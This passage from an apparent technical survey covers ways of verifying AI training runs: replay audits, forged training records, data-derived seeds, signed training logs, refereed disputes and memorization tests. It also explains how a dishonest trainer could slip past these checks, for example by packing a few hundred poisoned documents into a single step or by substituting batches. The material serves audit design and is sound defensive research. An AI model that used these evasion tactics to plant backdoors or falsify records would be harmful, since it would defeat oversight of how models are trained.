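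The system increased training time by up to 19 percent and memory use by up to 11 percent for a language model with 2 billion weights on two H100s. Liu and Sharma compared it with a design by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), *Probabilistic audits for verifiable training and outcome improvement in decentralized learning*, which also replays random steps but relies on resource-intensive copies of the full training state. The fingerprints were much faster on a model with 100 million weights.

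In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always detected data that the trainer had secretly added, removed or exchanged, at every amount that earlier research had found was enough to corrupt a model. But they spread the false data evenly over the run, which a dishonest trainer would not have to do.

### Why a small addition can slip through

In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model stays small and roughly the same as models and datasets grow. In a larger run, the harmful documents therefore make up a smaller share of the data without becoming less effective.

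Suppose 250 documents are enough. If the trainer adds one to each of 250 steps, a system that replays 1 percent of the steps has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of them. If the trainer puts all 250 into a single step, the chance is 1 percent. They would easily fit, because a main-phase step of OPEN-1B has 1,152 sequences, and 250 documents of up to 4,096 tokens each would take up about a fifth of it.

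Even OPEN-1B's exact replay would expose the false step only if the auditor replayed the right segment out of about 810, so a more sensitive comparison would not help here. Replaying ten random segments would find the step 1.2 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it would require replaying 770. With more checkpoints, the auditor would still have to replay 95 percent of the run for the same chance.

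A backdoor planted in a single step is less certain to last, because later training might weaken it, particularly if the trainer planted it early. An auditor could therefore always replay the final segments and choose the rest at random. The trainer would then have to hide the documents earlier in the run and perhaps use more of them. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly later training weakens the documents' effect.

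*PoTS* (2025) proposes checking steps for backdoors during training, so that the auditor can intervene before the model is finished. The auditor compares only some of the model's layers, starting with the last one, which produces the predictions, and can add layers for more confidence. Comparing fewer layers reduces the computation needed for each check, so the auditor can check more steps. A trainer who needs only one false step can still expect to avoid detection unless the checks cover most of the run.

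## How can a trainer be held to one dataset and one record?

A training record can pass every replay and still be false. Replays show that the declared data lead from each checkpoint to the next, within the tolerance, but other data might do so too. A trainer who used forbidden data could look for permitted data that fit the same checkpoints and declare those instead.

### Two batches, one update

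A training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch, so different batches can produce the same update. Suppose a model has a single weight, and a batch of two documents gives gradients of 1 and 5. Another batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same average, 3, and would move the weight by the same amount, so an auditor can't tell from the weights before and after the step which batch the trainer used. Exact matches are much harder to find in a real model, because the averages must agree for every weight at once, but a near match is enough if the auditor accepts a tolerance.

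Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied what this means for deletion. The European Union's data protection law lets people demand that a company delete their data, and a company that trained a model on those data may have to retrain it without them. The researchers showed that a dishonest company could keep the model and edit the record. They call a record valid if every step i satisfies

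‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε

Here wᵢ stands for the weights, xᵢ for the batch, g for the training step and ε for the tolerance. To forge the record, the trainer keeps all the weights and replaces each batch that contains the unwanted document with another that also satisfies the condition. This is easier than forging a record for a stolen model, because a thief has to invent all the checkpoints, while the trainer already has genuine ones and needs new data for only a few steps.

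Large batches make a training record easier to forge. If a batch contains b randomly drawn examples, the chance that its update differs from the average update by ε or more is at most σ² ÷ (bε²), where σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. As b grows, two batches from the same source therefore become more likely to give nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues proved that a trainer who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples can enlarge almost any dataset into one whose record also fits a completely different dataset, to within any tolerance above zero.

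They also tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each step that had used the unwanted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the replacements came from a pool of only 1,000 images.

### How good are the forgeries?

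An error of 10⁻⁶ reveals a forgery only if honest replays differ by less than that. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), using the same kind of digit network and three others. Repeating a step of the digit network gave differences of about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and about 10⁻⁷ on a different one. When the researchers replaced whole batches in the four networks, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest difference in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that makes honest replays differ more.

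Replacing a single example is easier. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, some forgeries came within the range of the noise between honest runs. These forgeries mostly replaced examples that the model already predicted well, since such examples hardly affect the gradient. But a forger has to replace the example in every epoch, including the early ones, when it usually had a larger effect.

An auditor who knows the noise level can therefore detect the known forgeries in most cases, but that level is hard to determine. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who measures a noise of 10⁻⁸ on one GPU and uses that as the tolerance. An honest trainer with another type of GPU might differ by 10⁻⁶ and fail. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let the honest trainer pass, but it would also admit forgeries as close as the best that Thudi and colleagues made.

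Requiring an exact match on the trainer's type of chip avoids this problem, and no known forging method achieves one. For simple networks, infinitely many batches give exactly the same gradient if the inputs can be any numbers. But pixel values in a forged image must be whole numbers between 0 and 255, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a batch that meets this limit and still gives the same gradient is computationally infeasible. Text is similarly restricted, because every input must be a token from a fixed list. The auditor should also check the batch size, since *zkUnlearner* (2025) notes that a forged batch can contain fewer examples than the original.

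Nobody has proved that better forgeries are impossible. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a trainer can never prove from weights and records alone that it left certain data out, and can at most show that it followed a procedure designed for outside inspection. Such a procedure must prevent the trainer from choosing the data after the run.

### What a proof of training data requires

Choi and colleagues define the goal formally. An honest trainer follows a protocol P on data D\* with settings M\* and obtains the final weights W\* and some evidence J\*:

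(W\*, J\*) = P(D\*, M\*, c₁)

The term c₁ stands for hardware noise. The auditor runs a test V, which returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject and may involve random choices, c₂. The protocol is a valid proof of training data if

Pr[V(D\*, M\*, J\*, W\*, c₂) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ₁

and if, for every false account (D, M, J) with D ≠ D\* that a trainer could feasibly compute,

Pr[V(D, M, J, W\*) = 0] ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. If both were 0.01, the auditor would accept at least 99 percent of honest accounts and reject at least 99 percent of false ones. As in Shavit's design, the dishonest trainer may use more computation than the original run took.

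In practice, the evidence J consists of the run's checkpoints, and the protocol has to meet two requirements. Faithfulness means that the auditor can detect, by replaying the training, checkpoints that the declared data would not have produced. Uniqueness means that the trainer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same weights if the model were actually trained on it. Replay cannot test uniqueness, because the second dataset would also pass.

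Taken literally, the definition covers a dataset that differs from the true one by a single letter. Choi and colleagues do not claim to meet that standard, and they list narrower goals for different audits. An auditor checking a limit on computation may only need to know that the trainer did not use twice the declared amount of data, while one looking for a backdoor has to worry about a few hundred documents.

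### A seed made from the data

To make the dataset unique, Choi and colleagues compute the run's random seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators then expand s into the starting weights and the order of the documents.

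If the trainer changes one bit of one document, that document's hash changes, and so does the seed. The new seed gives unrelated starting weights and moves almost every document to a different place in the training order. If the trainer replaced a document that the model saw at step 500, the recorded starting weights and batches would no longer match the dataset, so the trainer would have to train again with the new seed. This would produce a different model, honestly trained on the edited data.

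The seed also blocks another attack, in which the trainer constructs examples whose gradient pushes the weights towards a chosen target. This requires knowing the weights at that step. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the examples, so the trainer can't know them before choosing the examples.

The auditor hashes the documents to recompute the seed, then checks that the starting weights and document order it produces match the record. This takes very little computation. The auditor still has to confirm that training followed that order, either by replaying segments or by using a statistical test of which documents the model saw most recently, which needs less computation. A freely chosen seed, such as OPEN-1B's 42, also lets an auditor work out the batches, but it does not tie the starting weights to the data.

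*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a related design in which the trainer commits to the dataset and its sources before training, for example with a Merkle tree, and draws the batches from a shared seed. The auditor can then recompute which examples belong in each batch, and checks cryptographic proofs instead of replaying the training.

### Where the seed stops helping

The argument for the seed treats the hash function as if it returned completely random values, which no real function does. Cryptographers often make this simplification, and it is probably the least serious concern.

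The trainer has some choice over r, because it can try about 4.3 billion values and keep the one it likes best. For example, two particular documents will both land in the last thousandth of the run about once in a million tries, so a trainer could arrange this with little computation. It could not realistically do the same for 250 documents. An auditor could remove this choice by picking r after the trainer has committed to the dataset.

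Uniqueness also requires that different starting weights lead to different finished models. A model with a single linear layer doesn't meet this requirement, because its loss has one lowest point and training reaches it from any start. A trainer could adjust the data slightly, use the new seed and still end up with about the same weights. Larger networks have many equivalent end points. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements. Choi and colleagues offer an informal argument that a random start is therefore very unlikely to lead to one particular arrangement. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart.

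The trainer also has to know the data in advance. If the data arrive in instalments, the trainer can compute a new seed for each one, as long as the instalment is large enough. An instalment of twelve documents has only 479 million possible orders, so a trainer could search through all of them. The method does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes.

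A dishonest trainer can also evade the seed checks by mixing in undeclared data. It computes the seed from the declared dataset and uses the correct starting weights and order, so every check passes, but it inserts batches from a second dataset between the declared ones. To find the extra batches, the auditor has to replay the segments that contain them or have a trustworthy log of each step.

### A log written during training

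Liu and Sharma's system produces such a log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Changing an old entry would therefore break every later link. The software also signs each entry with a secret key that it uses only once, then derives the next key from it. For each training step, it does the following:

1. Before the update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
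2. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and the new hash of the optimizer's state.
3. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from a hash of the entries so far. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update on the recorded batch, and compares the fingerprint and the whole optimizer state. It also writes one randomly chosen weight from each of the two computations into the log.
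5. It signs the entry and adds it to the chain.

The trainer cannot search for a convenient draw by changing small details of the record, because the hash includes secret material inside the software. It also cannot keep restarting the run until the draws turn out well, because each run has a registered number and the auditor rejects any run that stops early. That rule would be a problem for long runs, which often stop for legitimate reasons; OPEN-1B's training, for example, broke into seven stretches.

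The fingerprint makes small changes to the weights hard to hide. Suppose a row of weights is (2, 5, 3) and the software multiplies it by the column (1, 2, 1), which gives 2 + 10 + 3 = 15. A trainer who alters the row has to change at least two weights to keep the total at 15, for example to (4, 4, 3). With l random columns instead of one, the trainer has to change at least l + 1 weights within any row they alter, in exactly the right proportions, to keep the fingerprint the same.

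A trainer could hide undeclared documents in the code of the update program. The software therefore extracts the compiled program for one step, measures its size and uses that same program for every replay. The size limit has to be strict, because 250 documents of 4,096 tokens each take up only about 4 megabytes.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It detected changes to the training data about as often as expected in theory. The statistical tests of Choi and colleagues were much worse at detecting additions, because an auditor cannot test for undeclared documents. The system increased training time by 19 percent for the largest model. In a smaller model, most of the added time was spent copying the optimizer's state off the GPU and waiting for the log. The auditor can check the log as it arrives, on one processor core and without storing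 all of it.

### Looking up a text in the log

The log also allows anyone to ask whether a given text was in the training data. For this, the software hashes every stretch of L consecutive tokens in each batch:

h = t₁a^(L−1) + t₂a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

The t's are the tokens' numbers, a is a fixed base and p is a large prime. This type of hash is fast because the software can compute each value from the previous one. With L = 3, a = 10 and a p too large to affect the results, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give 314 and then 141. To get 141 from 314, the software drops the 300, multiplies 14 by 10 and adds 1.

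Someone can check whether a poem was used in training by hashing each stretch of L tokens in it and searching the log for those hashes. A match shows that the stretch was in a batch, barring a hash collision. If the poem has at least L tokens and nothing matches, no recorded batch contained L consecutive tokens of it. The log can therefore support a claim that the trainer used a text or that it did not, without the trainer having to publish the data. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard checks a collection of known datasets in this way and displays how much of a run's text it could identify.

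This weakens secrecy somewhat, because anyone who can guess a confidential passage can find out whether the trainer used it.

### What the guarantee rests on

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes and that the chance of a false run passing falls with every false step. How quickly that chance falls depends on the kind of cheating. Undeclared data normally change the optimizer's running averages, which a replay compares in full, so each affected step has a 1 percent chance of being discovered. If a trainer alters only the weights and preserves the fingerprint, the proof relies on the single weight that the software picks at random. With 2 billion weights and a fingerprint of 20 columns, the guaranteed chance of discovery is about one in ten billion per step.

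The experiments were more encouraging than this bound. Liu and Sharma took a finished model with 100 million weights and tried to change its behaviour on chosen texts using only changes that should not affect the fingerprint. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model. It would have stayed the same in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors probably revealed the changes, and a more careful attacker might avoid those errors. A trainer cannot simply swap the final model, because the log also contains an ordinary hash of each released checkpoint.

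All of this depends on the program that writes the log. The proof assumes that cryptography guarantees the program's output, but that would have been too slow for the experiments, so Liu and Sharma tested a disguised program that shares a Python environment with the trainer's own software. If the trainer can extract the signing key or alter the program, it can write any log. Liu and Sharma had no professional security audit. They gave the software to an AI agent based on Kimi K3 and told it to produce a valid but false log. It had not succeeded after eight hours, which is weak evidence about what a company could do with several months and a strong motive. A chip that signs a statement of the code it ran could provide better protection, if the auditor trusts the chip.

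The log also begins with whatever starting weights the trainer supplies. If these come from an earlier model, that model may have learned from undeclared data. For a run from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed would rule this out, and the log would reveal the interleaved batches that the seed can't detect, but neither group tested the two methods together.

### What "not used" can mean

Even in a perfect log, the hashes show only whether L consecutive tokens of a text appeared in a batch. This can be far from what people care about, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could produce exactly when given the first half. Then they deleted those sequences from the data and trained again. The new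 models could still complete about 40 percent of them.

Some completions, such as counting, were easy to guess. For others, the data still contained near copies or shorter fragments. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, about 1 percent of the sequences remained.

A trainer can exploit this deliberately. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to reproduce six chosen texts from data that, by the usual definition, did not contain them. One method was to train on many short, overlapping pieces. If a log uses stretches of 50 tokens, a trainer could hide a book from a search by cutting it into pieces of 40 and surrounding each with unrelated text. A smaller L would catch the pieces but would also flag common phrases and standard legal wording.

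Honest researchers face the same limit. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) required texts that were not in OLMo 2's training data. Because the data are public, the researchers could search all 8.3 tebibytes. They removed 156 candidates that shared at least 40 consecutive words with the data, but they warn that shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases may remain.

Testing the finished model does not settle which data it was trained on either. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that standard tests confuse a document with close variants of it. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test to rule out the use of a whole dataset, which is easier than ruling out a single text.

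Liu and colleagues trace the problem to information that enters while someone prepares the data. For example, a developer must have a book to cut it into overlapping pieces. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) therefore recommends that definitions of training data cover the final text, where the data came from, and how the developer processed them. An auditor would then need records of the data preparation, which the training log does not contain.

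The problem extends to earlier models when a model wrote some of the training data. A trainer could train one model on a forbidden book, have it write summaries and exercises, and train a second model only on those. The second model's log would correctly show that no batch contained the book. To support the broader claim that the book did not influence the second model, the trainer would also need logs for the first model and for any model that wrote training data for the first. If the text came from a commercial model whose developer publishes no log, the trainer cannot support that claim.

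## How is a disagreement between two versions of a run settled?

Even when a trainer has committed to one record, an auditor who replays part of it may get different weights, and the trainer may then say the auditor made the mistake. The same problem arises when a customer pays two contractors to train the same model and they return different weights. The customer usually hired contractors because it could not do the training itself, so it cannot repeat the run to find out who is wrong.

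A majority vote among contractors works only if most of them are honest. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a client with little computing power can get the right answer as long as at least one contractor is honest. If two computations start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where their results differ. A referee, who may be the client, has to repeat only that step to settle the disagreement. The original prototype worked on ordinary Windows programs, and *Verde* adapts the method to neural networks.

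### Finding the disputed step

Suppose trainers A and B each carry out a run of 100,000 steps from the same starting weights. Both commit to a hash of the weights and the optimizer's state after every step, and their final hashes differ. The referee asks each for the hash after step 50,000. If the two match, the referee searches the second half of the run, and otherwise the first half. If B secretly changed the data at step 61,803, the search begins like this:

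| Round | Compare hashes after step | Result | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Same | 50,001–100,000 |
| 2 | 75,000 | Different | 50,001–75,000 |
| 3 | 62,500 | Different | 50,001–62,500 |
| 4 | 56,250 | Same | 56,251–62,500 |
| 5 | 59,375 | Same | 59,376–62,500 |

Seventeen rounds are enough to isolate one step, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Even if B lies about the hashes, the search ends at a step for which both trainers report the same starting state but different results. If A is honest, that starting state is correct, so A's result is correct and B's is wrong.

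Hashing the state after every step takes time, about 15 seconds per hash for a language model with 8 billion weights on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. In *Verde*, the trainers therefore save checkpoints only at intervals and send the referee all the hashes at once. They then repeat the interval in which the hashes first differ, with more closely spaced checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, the search narrows from 100,000 steps to 1,000, then 10, then one, so it takes three rounds instead of 17.

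With N checkpoints per round, each trainer repeats this share of the run during a dispute:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

The trainers would repeat about 1 percent of the run with 100 checkpoints and 5 percent with 20. With two, which amounts to searching by halves, they would repeat the equivalent of the whole run. More checkpoints need more storage. For the 8-billion-weight model, the weights alone take a few hundred gigabytes with 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes with 100. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step of OPEN-1B, so a referee could find a disputed step in that run just by comparing lists of hashes.

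### Finding the disputed operation

The referee may be unable to repeat even one step, because that requires loading a full checkpoint and running the whole model. Each trainer therefore lists the step's operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. Each entry contains the type of operation, where its inputs come from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. Neither trainer can now substitute a different list, because the hash it already gave for the state after this step is the root of a Merkle tree built from its list.

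The referee looks for the first entry that differs between the two lists. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the trainers list different operations or connections, the referee checks which one matches the agreed model.
- If they disagree about an input taken from the starting checkpoint, such as a weight, the referee asks for proof that it belongs to the checkpoint's Merkle tree, which only the honest trainer can give. If the input is the result of an earlier operation, the referee looks it up in that operation's entry, on which both trainers agree.
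- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs the operation.

For example, both trainers may agree that an operation multiplies the row (2, 3) by the column (4, 5), but A reports 23 and B reports 24. The referee computes 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 and rejects B's result. Real matrices are much larger, but the referee can split the multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. *Verde* estimates that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

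With more than two trainers, the referee settles the disputes in pairs until one result is left. If all the trainers are dishonest, the referee will accept a false result. The client therefore needs trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data centre. Each trainer should also commit to its result before seeing the others', so that none can skip the training and copy.

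### Why honest trainers have to get the same bits

With ordinary software, two honest trainers on different GPUs would soon have different hashes. The search would find only a harmless rounding difference, and the referee's computer might produce a third result. Everyone in *Verde* therefore uses RepOps, Gensyn's bitwise reproducible software.

Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights in 32-bit arithmetic on a single A100 took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with PyTorch. On the older T4, it took 374 percent longer. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer on an A100 with more memory. Most developers train in 16-bit arithmetic, which is much faster, so their slowdown would be larger if they switched to RepOps. OPEN-1B's software ran five to seven times slower than a 16-bit version on a cluster, which is probably a better guide to the slowdown they would see.

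In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) designed a dispute procedure that accepts small differences instead. They ran each model on several types of GPU, measured how much the results of each operation varied, and set limits at three times the largest differences. The procedure searches for the first part of the computation where the disputed results differ by more than these limits, and narrows it down to a single operation. It then calculates the largest rounding error the arithmetic could produce and rejects any result outside that range. If the result is inside the range, a committee repeats the operation and votes, using the stricter measured limits.

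The committee's vote guards against attacks that the calculated range allows. In tests on the language model Qwen3-8B, attackers who stayed within that range changed the next token to one they had chosen in up to 2.4 percent of attempts, and they never succeeded within the measured limits. However, the vote requires an honest majority, whereas exact computation requires only one honest trainer. Yao and colleagues also tested only finished models. During training, differences carry over from step to step, so two honest runs could diverge beyond the limits long before training ends.

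### Who pays for the second run?

The referee does very little work, but two trainers must each complete the whole run. At ordinary speed, this takes twice the computing time of one ordinary run. With the 67 percent slowdown it takes 3.3 times as much, and with a fivefold slowdown it takes ten times as much. In return, the client doesn't have to trust whoever repeats the run.

Optimistic verification is meant to avoid the second run. One trainer does the work, commits to its checkpoints and puts down a deposit. The client accepts the result unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, the trainer and the challenger go through the search, and the trainer forfeits the deposit if it loses. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, an auditor repeats the training, and the search produces evidence of where the two runs diverged. The client can use that evidence to refuse the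 model or sue the trainer, and can dispute the auditor's finding if it suspects the auditor is corrupt.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because nobody knows whether to challenge a result without first repeating at least part of the run. Someone needs a reason to do that work even when nearly all trainers are honest. *opML* (2024), which applies optimistic verification to machine learning on blockchains, shows that checking stops paying once the probability of cheating falls below

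C ÷ (R + L)

where C is the cost of a check and R + L is how much better off the checker is for catching a cheat than for missing one. If a check costs $100 and catching a cheat is worth $10,000, a checker who only wants money stops checking when fewer than 1 percent of trainers cheat. Trainers can then cheat safely as long as they do it rarely.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves more generally that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no system of rewards and penalties can produce a stable outcome in which the trainer and the checkers are always honest. When every trainer is honest, a checker does best by reporting "success" without checking. One possible remedy is to require checkers to submit something they could get only by doing the work, such as a mid-segment hash that the trainer has not yet revealed.

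### How large must the deposit be?

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* proposes that a second provider repeat one randomly chosen interval, with a penalty for cheating far above the payment for the job. *OVIG* gives a formula for the penalty. Let R be the payment, L the penalty, S the amount a dishonest trainer saves on computing, V any other benefit it gets from cheating, p the chance that an audit catches it, and η the chance that an audit wrongly rejects an honest trainer. Honesty pays better than cheating if

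L > (S + (1 − p)V) ÷ (p − η) − R

Suppose a contractor receives $100,000 for a run that costs $80,000 and could save $60,000 by skipping most of it. If p is 10 percent and η is 0.5 percent, the penalty must be more than about $530,000. If the contractor could also sell a backdoor in the model for $1 million, the penalty must be more than about $10 million.

A penalty that large would also drive away honest contractors. With a 0.5 percent chance of being wrongly penalized $10 million, an honest contractor would on average lose about $30,000 on this job. The client would have to pay more, check more of the run or reduce the false alarms. Exact computation would help, because an honest trainer should then fail only if its hardware or software is faulty.

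### What Gensyn has put into use

Gensyn says it uses its dispute procedure in Judge, a system for evaluating the outputs of AI models. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a setup in which several providers run the same evaluation and the search for the disputed operation is a fallback. Gensyn (2026) announced in April the launch of Delphi, a prediction market in which AI models decide the outcomes. In Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn states that anyone can rerun these decisions and that it will phase in deposits to secure the network.

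These descriptions come from the company itself and concern finished models. An evaluation is much shorter than a training run and doesn't build on thousands of earlier updates, so this use is little evidence of how well the procedure would settle a dispute over training.

### Hiring several providers for part of the run

A client can also compare several providers without exact computation. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who rents computers from several cloud providers and worries that one might plant a backdoor. One provider, the primary, trains the whole model in short stretches and returns the weights after each. The client secretly picks some of these stretches and has the other providers repeat them from the same starting weights.

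The client then compares the returned models by hiding parts of some test images and recording how each model's predictions change. It combines these results into a signature for each model. Honest providers' models should have similar signatures, and a backdoored model's signature should differ from them. The client looks for the tightest cluster among the distances between models, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the primary provider's model belongs with it.

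In the main experiments, the researchers trained image classifiers with eight honest providers and eight dishonest ones, each of which planted a different backdoor. Over 15 experiments, the method judged 239 of 240 providers correctly and falsely accused one honest provider. In a smaller test, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort news articles, and the method judged all five providers correctly.

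The method costs more than replay by a single trusted auditor. If n providers each train the m selected stretches of k steps, the extra work is

m × k × (n − 1) steps

In one image test, the run had 45 stretches. If 15 additional providers repeat the same stretch, they add a third to the training compute but check only about 2 percent of the run, so a backdoor planted in a single step would probably go undetected. Using fewer providers would take less compute, but Jia and colleagues found that the statistical test needed about six honest ones to work reliably.

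The method also relies on dishonest providers acting independently. If they outnumber the honest ones and return the same backdoored model, the client may mistake their cluster for the honest one. In one test, the method still worked when five of 15 simulated providers colluded, because the other ten were honest.

The comparison of signatures works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable replacement for models that generate text. *OVIG* tests an adapted version on the language model Qwen3-4B, with one dishonest provider and six honest ones. The dishonest provider changed 64 of 100 chosen answers and still passed. The test was part of a comparison with *OVIG*'s own method, but the result shows that a targeted change can be too small for a test of general behaviour to detect.

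### Where a second trainer is available

These methods suit outsourced training, where the client owns the data and can share it with several providers. The run also has to be cheap enough to repeat, at least in part. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on public data meets both conditions, and training on computers rented from strangers might too. Even then, agreement between providers shows only that they followed the client's instructions. If the client's dataset contains a backdoor, every honest provider will train it into the model.

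If a developer trains its own model on secret data, a second trainer would need that data, the code and a similar cluster, and the companies that own such clusters are often competitors. The developer would also have to pay for a repetition it may not want. Optimistic verification doesn't solve the secrecy problem, since a challenger needs the same material, and *OVIG* doesn't keep the data private during an audit.

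Searching for the disputed operation could still help if a developer lets an inspector replay segments on the developer's premises and their results differ. If both use software that reproduces results bit for bit, an outside referee could settle the disagreement from hashes and the inputs to one operation, without receiving the whole model.

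## Can data use be tested without repeating any training?

Replaying even one segment requires hardware like the trainer's and a working copy of the training code. Running a model on a document is much simpler and takes about a third of the computation of training on it. A model usually predicts documents from its training data slightly better than similar documents it has never processed, so an auditor can look for that difference instead of repeating any training steps. The hard part is choosing a suitable baseline for the comparison.

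### What a model remembers between checkpoints

Choi and colleagues found that the difference is largest right after the model has trained on a document. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define a memorization score:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The held-out documents come from the same dataset, but the trainer leaves them out of training. If the model's average loss on them is 3.2 and its loss on d is 3.0, the score is 0.2. Since a document can also score highly because it is easy to predict, the auditor looks at how much the score changed over segment i:

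Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

This change tends to be clearly positive for documents from segment i and close to zero for others. An auditor can use this difference to check the declared order of the data. By definition, half of all training documents have a change above the median. If the documents declared for a segment were unrelated to that segment, about 50 in a sample of 100 would have a change above the median, and 65 or more would do so only about 0.2 percent of the time.

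The same numbers give a limit on how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. The auditor finds the value of Δ that only 10 percent of the held-out documents fall below. Few documents that the model has just trained on fall below it, but skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them do. If the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, then

κ ≤ λ = (share of declared documents below the value) ÷ (share of held-out documents below it)

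If 2 percent of the declared documents fall below the value, the trainer skipped at most about 20 percent of all declared documents. An auditor can use λ to choose which segments to replay, but a high λ does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, because some documents fall below the value even in honest training.

### What the memorization tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. They also used the published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. On average, documents had their highest memorization score at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them, and the score then declined slowly.

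The researchers simulated several kinds of cheating with GPT-2. In one, the trainer stopped after the fifth checkpoint and made up the rest by mixing that checkpoint's weights with those of a finished model in gradually changing proportions. The loss on held-out text looked normal throughout, but the declared documents did not produce the expected rise in memorization. In another, the trainer joined the first nine checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of a different run. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the documents declared for the segments before the join.

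The researchers also had the trainer skip 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment. The limit λ was close to zero for honest segments and noticeably higher even when the trainer skipped only 5 percent. The limit also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but was too loose to be useful for the smallest. Memorization also faded towards the end of the smallest model's run, when the learning rate was low, but remained clear in the model with 1 billion weights. This suggests the tests would work better on large models, though the researchers tested no model close to the size of a frontier model.

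The auditor needs the equivalent of four loss calculations for each sampled document: two for the document, one for a held-out document and one for a random training document. Sampling 1 percent of the data takes 4 × 0.01 ÷ 3, or 1.3 percent, of the training run's compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would cost about $530,000 to $1.1 million at the rental prices used earlier. A sample of 0.1 percent, which would cost a tenth as much, was still enough to show the effect in the largest Pythia model. The auditor needs no special software, since rounding noise hardly affects an average loss.

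### Why undeclared data got through

The tests failed to detect undeclared data. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data consisting of computer code to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. The declared documents' scores stayed the same because the model had still trained on all of them.

The weights moved unusually far in the altered segments, so the auditor knew which ones to replay, and replaying them exposed the additions. But a trainer could keep the movement normal by skipping some declared documents to make room for the undeclared ones, or by secretly lowering the learning rate. A modest addition confined to a few segments would probably go unnoticed. Liu and Sharma give this weakness as a reason to record every step instead.

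An auditor who suspected that the trainer had used a particular collection of code could calculate the collection's memorization score at every checkpoint and look for a jump. The auditor would need a copy of the collection and a reason to suspect that it was used.

### Testing one document on the finished model

Outsiders rarely get intermediate checkpoints. A copyright holder may have only the finished model, or only the probabilities it assigns to words. With either, they can use membership inference to try to work out whether a particular document was in the training data.

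The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the document is low, but this confuses familiar text with easy text. A stronger test, LiRA, uses reference models for comparison. The tester trains many models by the same method, each on a random half of a large pool of documents, so that about half of the models have trained on the document in question. The tester then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that used it and another to the losses of those that didn't. The test statistic is the ratio

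p(loss | document used) ÷ p(loss | document not used)

Suppose the average loss is 2.8 with the document and 3.0 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. A loss of 2.7 for the suspect model would then be about 2.7 times as likely if the trainer used the document as if the trainer didn't.

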